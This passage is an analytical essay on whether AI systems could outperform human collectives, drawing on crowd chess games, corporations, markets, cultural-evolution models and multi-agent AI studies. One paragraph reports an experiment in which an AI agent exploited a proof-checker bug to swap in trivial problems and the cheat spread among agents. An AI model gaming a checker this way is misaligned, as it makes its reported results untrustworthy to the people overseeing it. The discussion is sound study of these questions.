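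The vote did affect what the team could consider. Krush's analysis of the game, *Kasparov Versus the World*, describes a risky capture on move 33 that might have been sound. She may have been the only coach who looked at it, and she doubted it could ever have won the vote. This is the same problem as with move 37, except that here a member of the group saw the unusual idea.

Later computer analysis of the ending showed that the World lost the game on move 54. The voters followed Krush, their best organiser, and passed over a move suggested by another coach, Étienne Bacrot, that would have held the draw. Crowther (2025), in *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*, instead blames the defeat on voters who ignored the key players' advice at a critical moment. Voters did reject Krush's recommendation on move 51, but the position was still a draw after that move.

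The game was also an imperfect test of one person against a group. Kasparov sometimes consulted two other players, and he later admitted that he had read the World Team's forum during the game, which gave him access to their ideas as well as his own.

Carlsen's match in April and May 2025 used Freestyle chess, in which the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order, so memorised openings are of little use. The World had five coaches and 24 hours for each vote. Chess.com had predicted in *Announcing*, its notice of the match, that Carlsen would almost definitely win, and by a wide margin, but the game ended in a draw after 32 moves. According to TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, Carlsen thought he had a small advantage early on but that his opponents then never gave him a chance.

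The team nearly lost a piece on move five. The move that would have lost it received 35% of the vote, only about 700 votes fewer than the winning move. According to *Magnus Vs. The World Update*, it led the early voting until a large discussion among the team turned people against it. Without discussion, the vote might well have ruined the game within a week.

The match does not show that 143,000 people together play as well as Carlsen. TarjeiJS counts 508,000 votes, or about 16,000 per move, so nearly nine out of ten members did not vote on a typical move. Carlsen also won two tournaments during the match and may have given it only part of his attention. The size of the crowd does not explain the result either. *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game* reports that a larger crowd lost later that year to Rozman, an International Master, one rank below grandmaster.

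Crowds can therefore play far better than their average member, at least with coaches and discussion, but no crowd in these games played clearly above the level of the best individuals. A company could do better than a public vote by hiring the champion and paying assistants to prepare openings, but it would still play at about the champion's level. Arbital similarly predicts that a company the size of Microsoft, playing Go in 2010, could find its strongest player but would probably lose to the world champion.

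### Whether outsiders can see the mistakes

Nobody can replay a company's year with a different strategy and see who wins, as they could with a chess game. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* offers two standards that do not need a contest. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict the direction of its errors, and instrumentally efficient relative to you if you cannot find a better strategy for its goals than the one it chose.

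An efficient agent can still be wrong. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you should not expect its estimate to be 10% too high. If you had a good reason to expect that, it could use the same reason to correct the estimate. Relative to most people, a modern chess program is instrumentally efficient at chess. A casual player who thinks one of its moves looks bad should assume the move is better than it looks.

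The short-term price of a heavily traded share is the closest familiar example of epistemic efficiency. Prices sometimes fall sharply, but hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10% change over the next month. As in a prediction market, traders who foresee an error can profit by trading on it, which corrects the price until the error disappears.

Nothing similar corrects the company itself. Arbital observes that a company's share price often rises when it dismisses its chief executive or abandons a policy that investors had thought foolish. Investors could see the mistake but could not make money by correcting it, so it lasted for years. Most companies do not even run internal prediction markets, which might improve their forecasts. Arbital suggests that the results would often embarrass overconfident managers. It concludes that corporations are neither epistemically nor instrumentally efficient,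 and so are not superintelligences.

Part of this argument is too strong. Investors can sometimes profit from a company's mistakes by buying a large stake and forcing a change of management. This is slow, expensive and uncertain, so it removes some large errors and leaves many smaller ones. A share price also combines the judgements of thousands of investors, so a rise after a manager's dismissal suggests that investors collectively knew better than the company, not that any one person did. A reply in the comments at AI Impacts similarly argues that efficiency is relative, and that a company may be less efficient than a market because the market draws on many more people.

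Even so, Arbital's main contrast seems right. Few outsiders could improve the wing of a Boeing aircraft, but many people can name a large company whose strategy they had good reason to think mistaken at the time. Arbital suggests that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, because the work is hard to divide among people, and that companies are usually worse at strategy than their cleverest employee. Members' interests can also conflict with the organisation's. For example, an executive may sensibly turn down a plan that would profit the company because it carries a risk of personal prosecution.

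Markets do better on one standard and worse on the other. They are close to epistemically efficient about certain prices, but they produce only numbers, and nobody knows how to pay traders $100 million and get back a nuclear reactor design that no engineer can improve. Of everything on Weyl's list, markets have the best claim to out-think all of us, though only on a very narrow task. Democracies do not obviously meet either standard, since a law can defeat its stated purpose for decades while experts of all parties point this out.

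### The reply that efficiency is the wrong threshold

A commenter on the Arbital page accepts that a corporation may not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but doubts that this matters much. Being efficient relative to humanity roughly means being smarter than people in every way. Most discussions of AI concern systems that are smarter in *some* ways, and a system's danger and economic value don't change abruptly when it surpasses people at the last remaining ability. However, it does become harder at that point for people to contribute anything useful.

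The commenter makes the good objection that epistemic efficiency is sufficient for many interesting effects but necessary for almost none of them. For example, an AI that could break into any bank's computers would be dangerous even if it regularly overestimated how long its own projects would take. People could predict those errors, so the AI would not be epistemically efficient.

According to the response on the same page, people often assume efficiency when a weaker assumption would do, but the idea is still useful as a check on careless predictions. If someone predicts that a very capable AI will fail by following a certain plan, and an ordinary person can think of a better plan within five minutes, the prediction is probably wrong. The response also uses efficiency to distinguish superintelligence from much weaker things, such as corporations, that people are tempted to treat as equally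 worrying. Both sides can be right. A system can be dangerous without being efficient, but corporations' obvious inefficiency is still a good reason not to use them as evidence of how a superintelligence would behave.

The commenter also thinks that people reason better about AI when they picture an "idealized corporation" instead of an idealised human, although neither picture is very good. A corporation has an odd mixture of strengths and weaknesses, does many things at once, and can pursue aims that few of its members share. Advanced AI may well have all these features, and people who imagine a single brilliant person tend to overlook them. If the comparison is right, a good method for keeping organisations true to their purpose might also help with AI, and vice versa.

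Arbital notes that even tobacco companies consist entirely of people, who would object to a plan that killed them along with everyone else. A board that decided on something monstrous would need employees to carry it out, and some of them would refuse or go to a journalist. An AI that worked like a corporation would not have this reluctance unless its makers had managed to build it in.

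## The argument that general AI would surpass human groups

Organisations are slow partly because people think and talk slowly, and exceptional staff are scarce. A company whose staff were all copies of one AI might escape both limits. Some researchers therefore expect general AI to do better than any human organisation. Their argument has four premises:

1. A machine can match a capable person at nearly all intellectual work.
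2. People can copy such a machine, run it faster and give it more memory.
3. The copies can share knowledge and coordinate better than people do.
4. No cost or obstacle cancels these gains before the machines reach the level of large human groups.

If all four premises are true, general AI would surpass those groups. Premises 1 to 3 could be true even if the advantages were too small to matter. Premise 4 rules that out. This brings it close to assuming the conclusion, so it needs the most evidence.

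The philosopher David Chalmers made an earlier argument of this kind in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will come, that it will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++, unless a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it. The step to AI+ depends on engineers building AI with a method they can extend, such as a learning program they can improve once it works. The step to AI++ depends on a "proportionality thesis" that more intelligent designers can build proportionately more intelligent machines.

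All of these thresholds compare a machine with individual people, and Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence. Many ordinary copies might be enough to surpass a human group, so the argument about groups doesn't require a mind far beyond any human's. But the copies have to work well together, which he hardly discusses. He mentions a "population explosion" of artificial researchers only in a footnote, where he credits the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff.

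### Whether a machine can match a capable person

Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should eventually succeed too. He also argues that the brain is a kind of machine, and that a close enough simulation of it would behave like a person. Some philosophers reply that such a simulation would lack understanding or consciousness. This lack wouldn't affect the comparison with groups, which depends only on what the machine can do.

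A more practical objection is that current methods may not be enough. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that they are not, because models still lack abilities such as learning continually from experience. Many researchers are working on these missing abilities, which seem more likely to delay progress than to block it permanently.

The words "nearly all" in premise 1 also matter, because if people still had to do a twentieth of the work on a project, one step after another, extra copies could make it at most twenty times faster. A million copies of a typical adult would not make a good cancer laboratory unless they could learn biochemistry, statistics and surgery. DeepMind's definition of AGI starts at the level of the median human, so the argument needs an AGI that can also learn specialist jobs as people do.

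### Copies, speed and memory

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow as computers improve. The table sets them beside the human equivalents.

| Advantage | What an AI can do | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Take in several books in seconds | Read a book in several hours |
| Processing speed | Think faster, or along many lines at once, on more hardware | Think at a nearly fixed speed |
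| Memory | Hold very large amounts in mind and memorise much of the internet | Keep a few things in mind at once |
| Changing hardware | Move to a faster or more efficient computer | Keep the same brain for life |
| Exact copying | Duplicate itself with everything it has learned | Train a successor over many years |
| Sharing experience | Pass on full records, or merge what several copies have learned | Explain in words or by example |

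How many copies could run depends on "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing hardware with how efficiently programs use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth by multiplying three yearly rates from about the past decade:

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

The estimate is the product of three yearly growth factors: computing power per dollar, spending on hardware, and improvement in algorithms. The product is rounded down to 10 because each factor is uncertain. Ten years of tenfold growth gives $10^{10}$, so for every copy of an AI that can run today, ten billion could run then, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

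Small errors in the yearly rates compound into a huge difference over ten years. With factors of 1.3, 1.8 and 2, effective compute would grow 4.68-fold a year and about five million-fold in a decade, 2,000 times less.

The growth in spending is the hardest part to believe. If spending multiplied by 2.5 each year, it would reach about 9,500 times its present level after ten years. Even $100 billion a year would become $950 trillion a year, several times what the world now produces. Rapid growth often levels off. David Thorstad (2024) illustrates this in *Against the singularity hypothesis* with a model from 1960 in which the human population became infinite by 2026.

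Genewein and colleagues also consider the case where spending stops growing. Better hardware and algorithms would still divide the cost of a fixed amount of AI work by at least four each year, or by about a million over ten years. A job that costs $1 billion in computing today would then cost just under $1,000. If hardware stopped improving too, a threefold yearly gain from algorithms would still allow about 59,000 times as many copies after ten years. The argument doesn't depend on having ten billion copies, so it could still hold if the estimate were much lower.

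It is less clear that developers would use the compute to run copies, because better models may need far more compute for each answer and companies may prefer to use it for research. Developers also cannot simply let one copy think for longer, because the performance of today's models levels off fairly quickly as thinking time increases, according to Genewein and colleagues.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He says the computers used to train it could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The copies could work on separate tasks or together, though the physical world or slower software might limit their speed.

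On paper, these numbers easily exceed the DeepMind threshold of 20,000 experts working for ten years. A million copies at ten times human speed would do ten million years of work in a year, so they would finish the experts' 200,000 years of work in about a week. If every step depended on the one before, they would need a year, which is still within the limit. But the calculation assumes that the experts' work is all thinking and that the copies waste no time coordinating. Amodei also assumes that each copy already beats the best individuals, which is a much stronger claim than premise 1.

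### How copies could coordinate

A human manager can talk to only a few people at a time, so large companies need layers of managers, and information gets lost between them. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee. Copies of an AI could also start with the same goals, which would remove some of the conflicts of interest that make human organisations inefficient. If one copy learned to diagnose a rare disease, the rest could have that skill the same day, while a hospital has to train each doctor separately.

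Being able to share everything might have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence that people form deep concepts partly because they communicate slowly. To explain a war or an illness in a few sentences, a speaker has to work out what matters. Machines that can exchange everything may never need to do this. However, models trained on human writing already seem to use many human concepts, so they may get the benefit without the slow communication.

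### Copies with the same blind spots

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct. 1,000 copies whose errors correlate at 0.9 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent judges, according to the effective-number formula for correlated errors.

Copies of the same small language model make very similar errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 models 529 questions requiring rough numerical estimates. Across the questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Combining 30 answers typically reduced the error by only 1.7%, compared with the 74–79% expected if the errors had been independent and equally likely to fall on either side of the truth. Averaging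 cancelled out the copies' random errors, but it could not remove the error that a model repeated each time it answered a given question.

Discussion didn't remove the copies' shared error either. In teams of five copies, three rounds of debate reduced disagreement by 93% but hardly changed this error. Copies that revised their answers without seeing any others improved at least as much as those that debated.

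The obvious remedy is to make the agents different. Developers can use several models, give agents different instructions or roles, or let them consult different data. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found that two different agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. Their explanation is that only agents with new evidence add much. In their model, each such agent has a chance $\alpha$ of uncovering evidence that the others missed, so after $K$ of them the remaining uncertainty is at most

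$$(1-\alpha)^K$$

of what it was at the start. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, at most 60% remains after one agent, 36% after two and 8% after five. Fifteen more agents that repeat the first one's reasoning leave it at 60%.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found much smaller benefits from variety. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 answers from different models would be worth only about 1.65 independent ones. A mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of each, on average. But none of the 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than copies of the most accurate model. Giving agents different methods for breaking down a problem seemed to help a little, though the result was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

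The type of mistake probably explains much of the difference between these findings. In one test by Yang and colleagues, a single agent got 50.8% of school mathematics problems right. A vote among eight agents from the same pool of small models got 90.5%, and giving the agents different personas raised this to 93.7%. Voting works well when agents make scattered arithmetic slips, because their wrong answers rarely agree, but it fails when a question has one tempting wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

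Mixing models may also help less as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger and more accurate models have highly correlated errors, even when different companies built them. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that if every pair of models is equally correlated, adding more models need not reduce the chance of error to zero. Different data may be a better remedy, just as it would help jurors who all rely on one misleading police report. Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test models that could look things up or reason at length, and the largest model they used was far smaller than the leading ones.

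Shared blind spots do much more harm when copies of an AI all judge the same question than when they divide up work. If a thousand copies each check a different part of a large program, they do a thousand copies' worth of checking, even though they would all miss the same kind of bug. Human experts also share errors, because they read the same textbooks, so shared blind spots don't prove that groups of people would win. But they can make a million copies far less reliable than their number suggests.

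### Experiments on groups of AI agents

Having many AI agents does not ensure that they coordinate well. In their study of the social network MoltBook, Li and colleagues posted simple mathematics problems with the necessary facts spread over several comments. Agents ignored 93 of the 103 posts, although 11 of the 12 attempted solutions were right. In an easier test, agents only had to read the last number in a sequence and write the next one. They ignored 35 of the 50 posts, and only 6 of their 17 comments continued the sequence correctly.

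The agents could usually combine information when they tried, but nobody had given them a reason to. A company of AI copies would assign tasks and require answers, so MoltBook is weak evidence about how well such a company would work. It is better evidence against the idea that a large population of capable agents will organise itself.

Fan and colleagues cite findings that even in deliberately organised teams, the effort of coordinating often grows faster than the benefits, and that beyond a certain size a team's performance can stall or fall. At that point, the team may do no better than a single agent given the team's whole budget, which is the comparison they recommend.

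Fast communication can also spread bad behaviour. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents at a simulated conference had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly to other agents, who began using it on unsolved problems. Some agents objected, tried to warn the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to punish the cheats. The experimenters thought such powers could have contained the cheating. If so, AI organisations may need their own auditors and rules, which would reduce their speed advantage.

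Agents do best on work that is easy to divide. Among other achievements, Genewein and colleagues list an AI run that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. They think that today's agent teams gain mostly from working in parallel, not from specialising. Premise 3 is therefore fairly plausible for large parallel jobs, but there is little evidence for it so far in work where specialists must build on one another's ideas.

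### Research that gets harder and experiments that take time

Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. In the 1950s, $1 billion of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers had to increase their research effort about 18-fold to keep improving their products at the same rate. Using AI systems as researchers wouldn't solve this, because the difficulty is in the problems themselves.

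But human groups face the same problems. If a new drug takes forty times as much research as it used to, it does so for humans and AI alike, and whichever can add researchers more cheaply has an advantage. Genewein and colleagues note that at tenfold growth a year, the number of artificial researchers would increase 18-fold in a little over a year at the same cost.

Thorstad is also arguing against a more ambitious claim, that a long period of accelerating growth will end with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts that diminishing returns may not severely limit research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Surpassing a large research field falls somewhere between these two cases, so his argument weakens premise 4 but doesn't refute it.

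His point about computing power has a similar limit. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has led at best to linear gains in performance. That makes an intelligence explosion less likely, but programs that improve linearly can still pass a fixed standard, as chess programs did when they overtook the world champion.

Physical experiments are a harder obstacle. Suppose a project takes ten years, and researchers spend four of them waiting to see how patients respond to a treatment. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need four years. It would finish before the human team but would not meet DeepMind's requirement of finishing in about a tenth of the time. It could save time by running fewer, more informative experiments or by simulating some of them. But Genewein and colleagues doubt that anyone could simulate a new organism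 precisely enough over long periods. AI's lead over human groups will therefore probably be smaller in medicine than in mathematics or programming.

People could also decide to stop developing AI. Chalmers thought this kind of obstacle more likely than a technical one. Genewein and colleagues expect accidents or public anger to create pressure for a slowdown, and economic and military competition to create pressure against it. A ban would prevent AI from surpassing human groups, but it wouldn't be evidence that AI couldn't surpass them.

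### One better mind

Another argument is that a single mind, even without copies of itself, might solve problems that no group of people can, just as no number of mice could prove a theorem. Bostrom calls such a mind a quality superintelligence.

Two of the experiments above give this idea modest support. On Colombian law, the best model beat a vote of 15, and on the estimation questions no mixture did significantly better than copies of the most accurate model. A group that only combines its members' answers can easily lose to a better individual. Neither experiment shows that such an individual would beat a group whose members build on each other's work.

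They also don't show that AI can become so much better than people. Chalmers suggests that small differences in ability can have very large effects. He says that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent but couldn't have designed a computer, so the example is about talent for design, not intelligence. These are good reasons to doubt an endless series of better machines, but they matter less here because a single large improvement might be enough to outdo a human group.

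A stronger doubt is whether models that learn from human writing can go beyond human concepts. Genewein and colleagues think a modern model trained only on texts written before Isaac Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. In 2025, Demis Hassabis proposed a similar test, asking whether an AI with only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could discover general relativity, and said that the AI of the time could not.

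AI has since produced important new results, including a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. In mathematics, a program can check a proof that no human would have found. In most fields, developers have no such check and can't easily train a model to give better answers than people can recognise. A single superhuman mind is therefore likely to appear first in subjects where answers are easy to verify.

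The DeepMind researchers point out that even if human concepts turn out to limit individual machines, large numbers of those machines might still outperform human organisations. A critic has to answer both the argument from copies and the argument from a better mind, because each can succeed when the other fails.

### What the first AGI could do

Many of the replies above rely on future growth in computing or better ways of organising agents. These replies support the claim that general AI could eventually surpass large human groups, which is much weaker than the claim that the first AGI would do so immediately.

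Much depends on how many copies can run at the start. Suppose a developer can afford to run 1,000 copies of the first AGI, each as productive as a human expert. They would do 1,000 years of expert work in a year, while the DeepMind group of 20,000 experts would do 20,000. If the number of copies grew tenfold a year, they would match the experts' yearly output after about 16 months. About a year later, there would be 200,000 copies, enough to do ten years of the experts' work in one year.

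Amodei expects that the computers used to train the system could run millions of copies of it straight away. Genewein and colleagues are more cautious and say that running hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers seems plausible "if not initially, then after a few years of technological progress". The number of copies depends on how much computing each one needs, and an AGI that has to think for a long time about every problem might need a great deal.

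Even with a million copies on the first day, somebody would have to work out how to divide the work, catch shared mistakes and stop bad shortcuts from spreading. People could start learning this with weaker systems, but methods that suit a hundred agents may fail with a million. The first AGI will also have uneven abilities. It might surpass a large company almost immediately at searching documents or checking code, but take years to surpass a research field that depends on slow experiments. Genewein and colleagues likewise think the future may be better described as a series of large changes than as a single jump when AGI arrives.

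## The argument that intelligence belongs to societies, not single minds

A research field may be hard for AI to surpass partly because its members use languages, instruments, schools and laws that earlier generations built. Some writers conclude that intelligence belongs to the whole society, not to any mind within it. They argue that human achievement depends on this inheritance and that a single person without it achieves little. They infer that comparing AI with individuals measures the wrong thing, and that no single system could replace the whole society. The claims about people have much better support than the conclusions about AI.

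### The collective brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, one of the best-known defenders of the claims about people, argues that humans stand out among animals because they copy one another accurately enough for knowledge to build up over generations. He calls a population that does this a "collective brain". *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* compares individual innovators to neurons, none of which is essential to a thought.

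No member of such a population has to know everything the population knows. According to *The origins of human cumulative culture*, one BaYaka population in Congo knew 32 medicinal plants between them, but nobody knew them all. People can also improve a remedy over generations without understanding why it works, by copying whoever gets the best results.

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned the idea into a model. Everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the one before. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and a larger group is likely to contain a better best copy. The average skill $\bar z$ then changes each generation by

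$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

$N$ is the number of people who learn from each other, $\alpha$ is the skill that a typical copy loses, and $\beta$ measures how widely copies vary. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, and $\alpha$ is 5 for making a club and 7 for making a net. In a group of 1,000 people, both skills improve. If the group shrinks to 300, club-making still improves by about 1.3 a generation, but net-making declines by about 0.7. The group needs about 620 members to maintain its net-making and about 80 to maintain its club-making.

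### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans began to arrive in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone ones from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then vanished from the record. Henrich thinks isolation left too few people sharing skills to maintain the harder ones.

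Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reply that there is firm evidence of Tasmanians giving up only one kind of artefact, the bone point. Bone points were easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough, while Tasmanians kept making harder things, such as woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes. Losing an easy skill and keeping difficult ones is the opposite of what the model predicts.

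The critics also object that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the best craftsman. In their simulations, group size made no difference when everyone learned only from a parent. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later that year, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that the original model already covered this. If people copy the best person in a fraction $p$ of cases and their parents in the rest, $p$ multiplies the whole right-hand side of the formula, so skills change more slowly but the group size at which gains turn into losses stays the same. Group size stops mattering only if nobody copies the best person.

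Evidence from other places is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside other possible causes, and only two found that it mattered. Henrich and colleagues object that several of the negative studies used census figures for groups in close contact with their neighbours, whereas the theory concerns everyone who shares information. They also cite laboratory experiments in which larger groups built up more skill. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* found that, in an experiment with paper planes, flights got longer over the generations only when each learner had one person to copy, rather than two or four. The extra designs may have overloaded people's memories.

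Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that small groups lose complex skills. But the dispute is about group size, and both sides accept that Tasmanians learned to build canoes from other people.

### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet applied this reasoning to AI in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, surroundings and a culture as well as a brain. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would have spoken a language of perhaps 5,000 words and never learned to read. Children who grow up without human company do not acquire language even when they return to society. He concluded that a superhuman brain in a human body today would probably achieve no more than a clever person does, because its surroundings would limit it. He thought that billions of people working over thousands of years might create superhuman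 AI, but that no single AI could then create something greater than itself.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. He pointed out that humans became much smarter than chimpanzees even though both depend on their bodies and surroundings. Sharing a culture does not close that gap. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. She learned to use a spoon and obey spoken instructions, but never to talk. Culture helps little without a brain that can use it, so a better brain might get more out of the same culture.

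Children raised without human company are weaker evidence for this argument than they seem. Yudkowsky compares them to animals and people who grow up without light and don't develop normal vision. Brains came to rely on light because it was always present during evolution, not because it contains the instructions for seeing. The same may be true of human company. So even if a human mind needs a human childhood, it doesn't follow that every kind of mind needs one.

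His best counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's Go program that learned without human games. People had built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and no one person could have reinvented it. AlphaGo Zero surpassed that knowledge after three days of playing against itself. So a single system can sometimes get further than civilisation has.

Go is an unusually favourable case, though, because a computer can play millions of games without waiting for experiments in the outside world. AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to Chollet's general rule, but it doesn't show how many subjects are like Go. The theorems AI has since proved suggest that mathematics is one of them.

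Chollet also observed that science has advanced at a roughly steady pace despite its growing resources, and blamed bottlenecks that better brains would not remove. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent progress has been steady, but attributes this to human bureaucracy. He guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had no faster computers for their experiments, progress might speed up only fiftyfold, which would still mean fifty years of progress in one year.

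### Whether AI stands outside society

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), a linguist and a biologist at the University of Western Australia, argue in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* that it is a "category error" to treat AI and human intelligence as competing on the same terms. They write that human intelligence arises from cooperation, shared language and physical experience, while AI systems process information in isolation. They conclude that talk of AI surpassing human intelligence is mostly hype.

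The argument is right that when an AI beats one person at an exam, this is little evidence that it could beat a society. But an individual is sometimes the right comparison. A hospital that wants AI to read its X-rays needs to know how the AI compares with the radiologist who would otherwise read them. An exam also never measures a mind on its own, because the candidate uses language and mathematics that other people created. A language model uses them too, since it learned from what people wrote.

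If the comparison were a category error, saying that AI falls short of human intelligence would make no sense either. Researchers can also compare a machine with a collective directly, as DeepMind's threshold of 20,000 experts shows.

The claim that AI works in isolation is out of date. AI agents have acted together to boycott a simulated mathematics conference. They may have been imitating human behaviour without understanding it, but a comparison with human groups depends on results.

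Rodriguez Louro and Rodger's point about the written record is better. They report that about 80% of online content is in ten languages, although people speak more than 7,000. Much of what a community like the BaYaka knows may never have been online. A model trained on text therefore learns only part of human culture, and learns least from people who write little.

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, distinguishes more sharply between having a culture's products and taking part in its process. A model that has read every court judgment has not decided a case, or written an opinion that later judges followed or rejected. Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, adds an "institutional constraint", which is that much human problem-solving depends on rules, offices and procedures that outlast the people who use them. A ship's crew, for example, may find the ship's position by using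 instruments and a routine for combining their readings, without any one sailor working it out alone. Bakshi argues that a system outside such institutions lacks part of what general intelligence requires.

According to Bakshi, no AI in use by early 2026 took part in this process. That claim is harder to defend now, at least in mathematics. When an AI proves an important theorem and mathematicians build on the proof, the AI has added to what the next generation will learn. Other institutions admit members by their own rules. A parliament could let an AI sit as a judge by passing a law, even if the AI had not changed.

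Institutions also make up for human limits. Courts write down their reasons partly because judges forget, retire and die, and a system that kept perfect records might need less of this help. Bakshi's only example of general intelligence is human, so it is hard to separate what every intelligence needs from what humans happen to need. Bakshi also accepts that existing research does not settle whether a single AGI would be insufficient or "merely incomplete". An incomplete AGI could gain what it lacked by joining human institutions.

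### Knowledge that no centre can gather

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave another reason to doubt that one mind could replace a society. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the knowledge an economy depends on never exists in one place. A shipping agent knows which vessel will sail half-empty this week, and a foreman knows which machine is about to fail. People cannot put some of this knowledge into words, and some goes out of date before anyone can report it.

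Hayek thought that prices let people use knowledge spread across a society without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without needing to know that the mine closed.

A cleverer planner could not solve this problem by thinking harder, because the planner lacks information, and people may have reasons to hide it. Bakshi cites the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who showed that people will not report private information truthfully unless the rules give them a reason to. If a ministry allocates steel according to what each factory requests, every factory has a reason to ask for more than it needs. A brilliant planner might design better rules, but would still depend on what people report.

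AI weakens Hayek's argument in one respect, because sensors and digital records now capture a good deal of what only the foreman used to know. More importantly, copies of an AI could work in every port and factory, learn what local people know, and share it with each other more fully than people can. This would be roughly the decentralised arrangement Hayek recommended for people. His argument counts against a single all-knowing planner, but it is no reason to think humans will always have an advantage over a population of AIs. For now, humans do have an advantage wherever AI has no access, or where a skill takes years of handling real materials.

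### An intelligence explosion made of many minds

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, agree that intelligence is social, but they expect AI to increase it enormously through societies of people and AIs, not through one giant mind. In their history of intelligence, each earlier leap also created a larger thinking group. Primates lived in bigger troops, language let knowledge pass between generations, and writing and law let institutions outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy.

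Their evidence includes an experiment on two AI models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning included something like a debate between different viewpoints, with questions and corrections. By strengthening this pattern, the researchers showed that it helps explain why such models do better on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to debate, and the pattern also grew when training rewarded a model only for correct answers.

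This is good evidence that argument improves reasoning. It also counts against the view that intelligence needs a society of separate minds, because a single model can hold the debate alone. Evans and colleagues would call that model a society too, but the voices in its debate all come from one network, so they may share the same blind spots, much as copies of a model do.

They also describe agents that split a hard problem among new copies of themselves and then combine the results. They see MoltBook as an early glimpse of such societies, even though its agents have done poorly at solving problems together.

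Evans and colleagues warn that fear of a single superintelligent mind leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist". But regulators would face much the same difficulty if a society of AIs was smarter than their institutions. Evans and colleagues expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions. They say people will stay involved, but they don't show how much people would still contribute. Their forecast is about the form superhuman intelligence would take, and it is compatible with the claim that AI will surpass human groups.

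### People who use AI as the rival group

Evans and colleagues call a mixed team of people and AI a "centaur". It may be one person directing many agents, one AI serving many people, or any mixture of the two. Centaurs make it harder to say when AI has surpassed humanity, because people can adopt each new AI and become more capable themselves.

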